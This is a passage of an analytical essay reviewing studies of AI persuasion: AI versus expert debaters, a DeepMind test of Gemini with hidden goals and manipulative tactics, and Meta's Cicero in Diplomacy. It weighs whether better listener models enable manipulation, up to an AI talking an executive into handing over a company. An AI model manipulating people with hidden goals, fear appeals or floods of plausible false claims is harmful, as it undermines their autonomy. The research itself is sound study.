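The results in the table are on different scales and can't be ranked exactly, but the most impressive ones come from tightly constrained tasks. A player in the squares game had two options, and a reader in the scanner had six words to look at. By contrast, someone scrolling through Facebook can ignore an advertisement, and people in the political conversations could say whatever they liked. Most of them had probably heard arguments about immigration or taxes for years.

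The game with rare shapes was as constrained as the squares game, but its effect was much smaller, so constraint alone doesn't explain the pattern. Its players were trying to avoid the errors the adversary was meant to cause, and the adversary had no access to their responses. In the squares game, the players wanted only to earn money, and the adversary had access to their choices and controlled the payments. A system seems to work best when people have no reason to resist it and it controls their incentives. The strong conclusion requires large effects in the opposite situation, such as persuading an executive to hand over a company.

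The searches also differed in ways that might make political persuasion look harder than it is. The adversary in the squares game was trained for hundreds of thousands of steps and planned over a whole game, while the reward model in the political conversations chose among a handful of drafts, one reply at a time. None of these experiments trained a persuader to plan a whole political conversation against a model of human listeners and then tested it on people. Such a search might gain much more than 2.32 pp, or it might exploit the listener model's errors, as Meta's training began to do after too many steps.

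In the squares game, prediction and search produced the entire departure from 50%. In the political conversations, selection produced about a quarter of the total effect with the open models and about 6% with the commercial ones. The commercial models achieved the other roughly 94% when they sent the first reply they wrote.

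## Whether the advantage comes from understanding the listener

An AI's first reply could persuade people because the AI understands them, or because it has a lot of information about the subject and writes quickly. A car dealer who has memorised twenty years of crash-test results may sell plenty of cars without noticing much about the customers. If AI persuades people the way this dealer does, its success is poor evidence that better models of people make better manipulators.

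### A contest with expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, which covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuading models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to rely on information.

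The human experts had several advantages. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the ten stances themselves, spent about eight paid hours each on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 87 "selected laypeople" were the best of 1,154 online workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

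| Persuaders | Effect on listeners | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

These leads are based on AI's average across all three experiments. In their own experiment, the debaters trailed AI by 6.0 pp. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual persuader was 9.9 pp, 4 pp below AI's average.

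AI's lead is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no overall difference between models and people in seven earlier studies, which used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of its 12 comparisons involved a single written message, so writing faster could not have helped the model.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per listener and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. Clark reported a lead of 10.8 pence in *Import AI 462*, based on an earlier version of the paper.

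Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared 5 to 10 months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

### Making the AI write like a person

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a reply that long would take more than eight minutes.

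The researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by coaching 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. These debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. The researchers also created a *constrained AI*, whose replies were about as short and slow as the debaters' had been.

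| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Deficit to unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 pp |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | about 5 | 4.1 pp |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 pp |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | none |

Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but it improved their persuasiveness by only 1.0 percentage point, which could easily be chance. The constraint had a much larger effect, reducing AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

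This result is strong evidence that AI does not beat experts by understanding listeners better. The constraint left the models' knowledge of policy and people intact. A persuader who understands the listener well should be able to pick the one argument that will work, and 55 words are enough to make it.

The listeners' ratings fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense of being understood by only about 7. AI's lead over people was also larger with listeners who knew relatively little about the issue (7.0 percentage points) than with those who knew more (5.4).

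Paying attention to the listener didn't seem to help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

### What the constraint leaves open

The constraint limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. A long reply has room for more claims, and an instant one may give the listener less time to lose interest or think of objections. Two more conditions would separate these effects: 294-word replies that arrive after 92 seconds, and 55-word replies that arrive at once. If the long, slow replies kept the advantage, length would be responsible.

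The 55-word limit may also have hidden some understanding of the listener, because it leaves a persuader less room to use what it has noticed. The models may also write unusually badly when told to write at that length, whereas the debaters were writing at their natural length.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains much of AI's advantage. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But the constrained AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made about 12 claims per conversation and they made about 5. The researchers fitted a line in which persuasion grows with the logarithm of the number of claims. On that line, if going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 pp, going from 5 to 12 should add about 3.3 pp. The debaters therefore seem to have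 persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they understood their listeners better than the AI did and chose claims to suit them.

Volume doesn't fully explain AI's lead over ordinary people either. The constrained AI tied with coached debaters, whose effect of 9.7 percentage points was 5 points larger than that of the random laypeople. The comparison is rough because the debaters and laypeople took part in different experiments, but the models must have had some other advantage over laypeople, such as knowing the issues, arguing well or understanding listeners to some degree.

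Making many claims might even substitute for having a listener model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may raise the chance of including the one that a particular listener finds most convincing. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of mattering to this listener. The chance that at least one matters is 23% with 5 claims, 46% with 12, and 85% with 37. An AI that makes 37 claims leaves the listener to find any that matter, whereas a persuader with a perfect listener model would need to make only one.

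Nobody has tested a constrained AI on donations, where the amount of information may matter less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. In the donation experiment, Claude was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Listeners rated it above the canvassers on this, but also on empathy and on helping them plan how to give. They may have rated it highly just because it had convinced them.

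### Conviction and manipulative tactics

AI might also persuade by sounding confident. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-choice questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. Because persuaders saw the correct answer to most questions, AI's knowledge gave it less of an advantage than it would in a debate about housing policy.

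Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded more people than the human persuaders did, whether arguing for right or wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did better than people only when arguing for wrong answers. An analysis of the messages suggested that the models expressed more conviction than people did. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't find the same pattern in the conversations from their own study. Their models used fewer emphatic words than people did, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce AI's lead.

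AI's advantage in the quiz shrank as the questions went on, while human persuaders stayed about as persuasive. A persuader that was learning about its listener should have improved. But the quiz takers were also gaining experience with their persuader, which misled them on about half of the questions.

If AI's strength were psychological insight, it should become more persuasive when told to exploit people's weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting someone to oppose a policy, put more money into a risky fund or prefer a particular dietary supplement. One version was told to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. Another had the same goal but was told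 not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed policy views more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. In the other subjects, manipulative instructions did help on some measures, such as making people more likely to switch to the other supplement.

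Listeners were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other people or cast doubt on the listener's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when it was already failing. The tactics were standard and need little knowledge of the individual, so the experiment is weak evidence about how effective they could be with a good model of the listener.

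In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, King (2026) stresses that success in one subject did not predict success in another. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on health. A general understanding of people should help with both. But the health cards were unusually persuasive, which made Gemini look worse by comparison, and its safety training may have made it cautious about medical subjects.

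The funds and supplements were fictitious, so Gemini knew nothing about them beyond what the researchers supplied. It still clearly outperformed the cards on investments. AI can therefore be persuasive without special knowledge of what it is promoting, although Gemini knew a great deal about investing in general and, unlike the cards, could answer questions.

### Cicero, a system with an explicit model of other players

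It is hard to study the listener model of an ordinary chatbot because it isn't a separate part of the system. Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, has separate parts for predicting people, planning and writing messages. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explained in 2022 how Cicero decides what to do and say:

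1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's usual moves from the board and the conversation so far. Call this prediction τ.
2. Cicero adjusts τ for self-interest. It assumes that each player chooses a mix of moves π to maximise u(π) − λD(π, τ), where u is the player's expected payoff and D measures how far π departs from τ. The larger λ is, the more closely Cicero expects players to follow their usual behaviour.
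3. Cicero picks its own best moves given these predictions. It also looks for the move by its negotiating partner that would help Cicero most, among those the partner is likely to make.
4. A language model writes candidate messages based on these moves. Filters remove nonsense, and Cicero then predicts how each remaining message would change the other players' moves and rejects messages that would leave it worse off.

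Suppose that after a friendly exchange, players in England's position keep the peace 80% of the time and attack 20%, but attacking is worth one point more to England. The second step multiplies the 20% by e^(1/λ) and rescales the two chances so that they add to 100%. Cicero then predicts a 40% chance of attack if λ is 1, and a 93% chance if λ is 0.25, even though England sounded friendly.

The fourth step is to search over messages using a model of the listener. Cicero does this only to reject bad messages, not to find the most persuasive one. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

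Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) argue in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero's success owed little to persuasion. They ran 24 new games between Cicero and people, and Cicero won 20. Before each round of negotiation, players entered their planned moves. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if a player then made a suggested move that had not been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9%.

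Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. Three of the seven copies could send meaningful messages in some games and sent random messages from old games in others. Meaningful messages gained them at most 0.2 extra supply centres (the territories that decide the game), with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. The researchers conclude that Cicero wins through strategy.

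Cicero may be more persuasive than its games with people suggest. The players knew a bot was playing and could usually tell which player it was. They suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as people did. The games between copies of Cicero can't show how its messages affect people. Cicero also evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn, so it couldn't plan to build a long friendship and then exploit it.

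Predicting people still seems to have helped Cicero. Bakhtin and colleagues report that an earlier system, which learned a version of the game without messages only by playing against itself, did badly in games with several people because it didn't follow human norms. A system that can predict people's decisions can plan around them without changing anyone's mind. For example, an AI that knew when an executive would approve a product launch could prepare for that day without mentioning it.

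### Two meanings of "a better world model"

The claim that a better world model makes a better manipulator can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, the world model includes facts about trams and taxes as well as facts about people, so an AI that persuades better because it knows more about trams supports the claim. On the narrow reading, the claim holds only if the improvement comes from a better model of the listener.

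The broad reading fits AI's lead over people better, but not perfectly. The constrained models lost their lead over the debaters despite keeping all their knowledge, and writing quickly is not part of a world model. The claims also didn't have to be true. In the 2026 contest, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A persuader may therefore need many plausible claims more than an accurate picture of the world, although knowing what people will find plausible is itself knowledge about people.

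The broad reading also makes the argument less alarming. More facts about trams might win over an undecided resident, but no number of facts about AI is likely to persuade an executive to hand over a company. The strong conclusion would still require a good model of that particular executive.

The 2025 political conversations give the narrow reading some direct support, because a reward model made open models more persuasive by choosing among their drafts. It helped commercial models much less, so this kind of prediction explains little of how persuasive leading models already are. The tests of personalisation and manipulative tactics, and the analysis of Cicero's messages, give no sign that a better understanding of people explains it either.

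In most of these tests, though, the AI knew very little about its listener. In MindGames, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what simulated listeners wanted, but it far outperformed people when it could see human listeners' survey answers. Moore and colleagues suggest that such models have learned which cues go with which behaviour, without a causal understanding of minds. That might be enough to manipulate a listener when the model already has a record of what they have said.

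An experiment could test the two readings by giving every persuader the same page of facts about an invented policy and the same limits on length and speed. Some AI persuaders would also receive a year of the listener's conversations with an assistant, and others a year of somebody else's. If the AI were several percentage points more persuasive with the listener's own history than with somebody else's, the result would favour the narrow reading. An experiment as large as the comparison between the constrained AI and the coached debaters would usually detect a difference of about 2.4 percentage points.

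The broad reading would gain support if, with length and speed held constant, extensive research on the policy helped AI persuade but the listener's history did not. If neither helped, and AI regained its lead over the debaters only when it could write 294 words at once, its advantage would come mostly from how much it can write and how fast.
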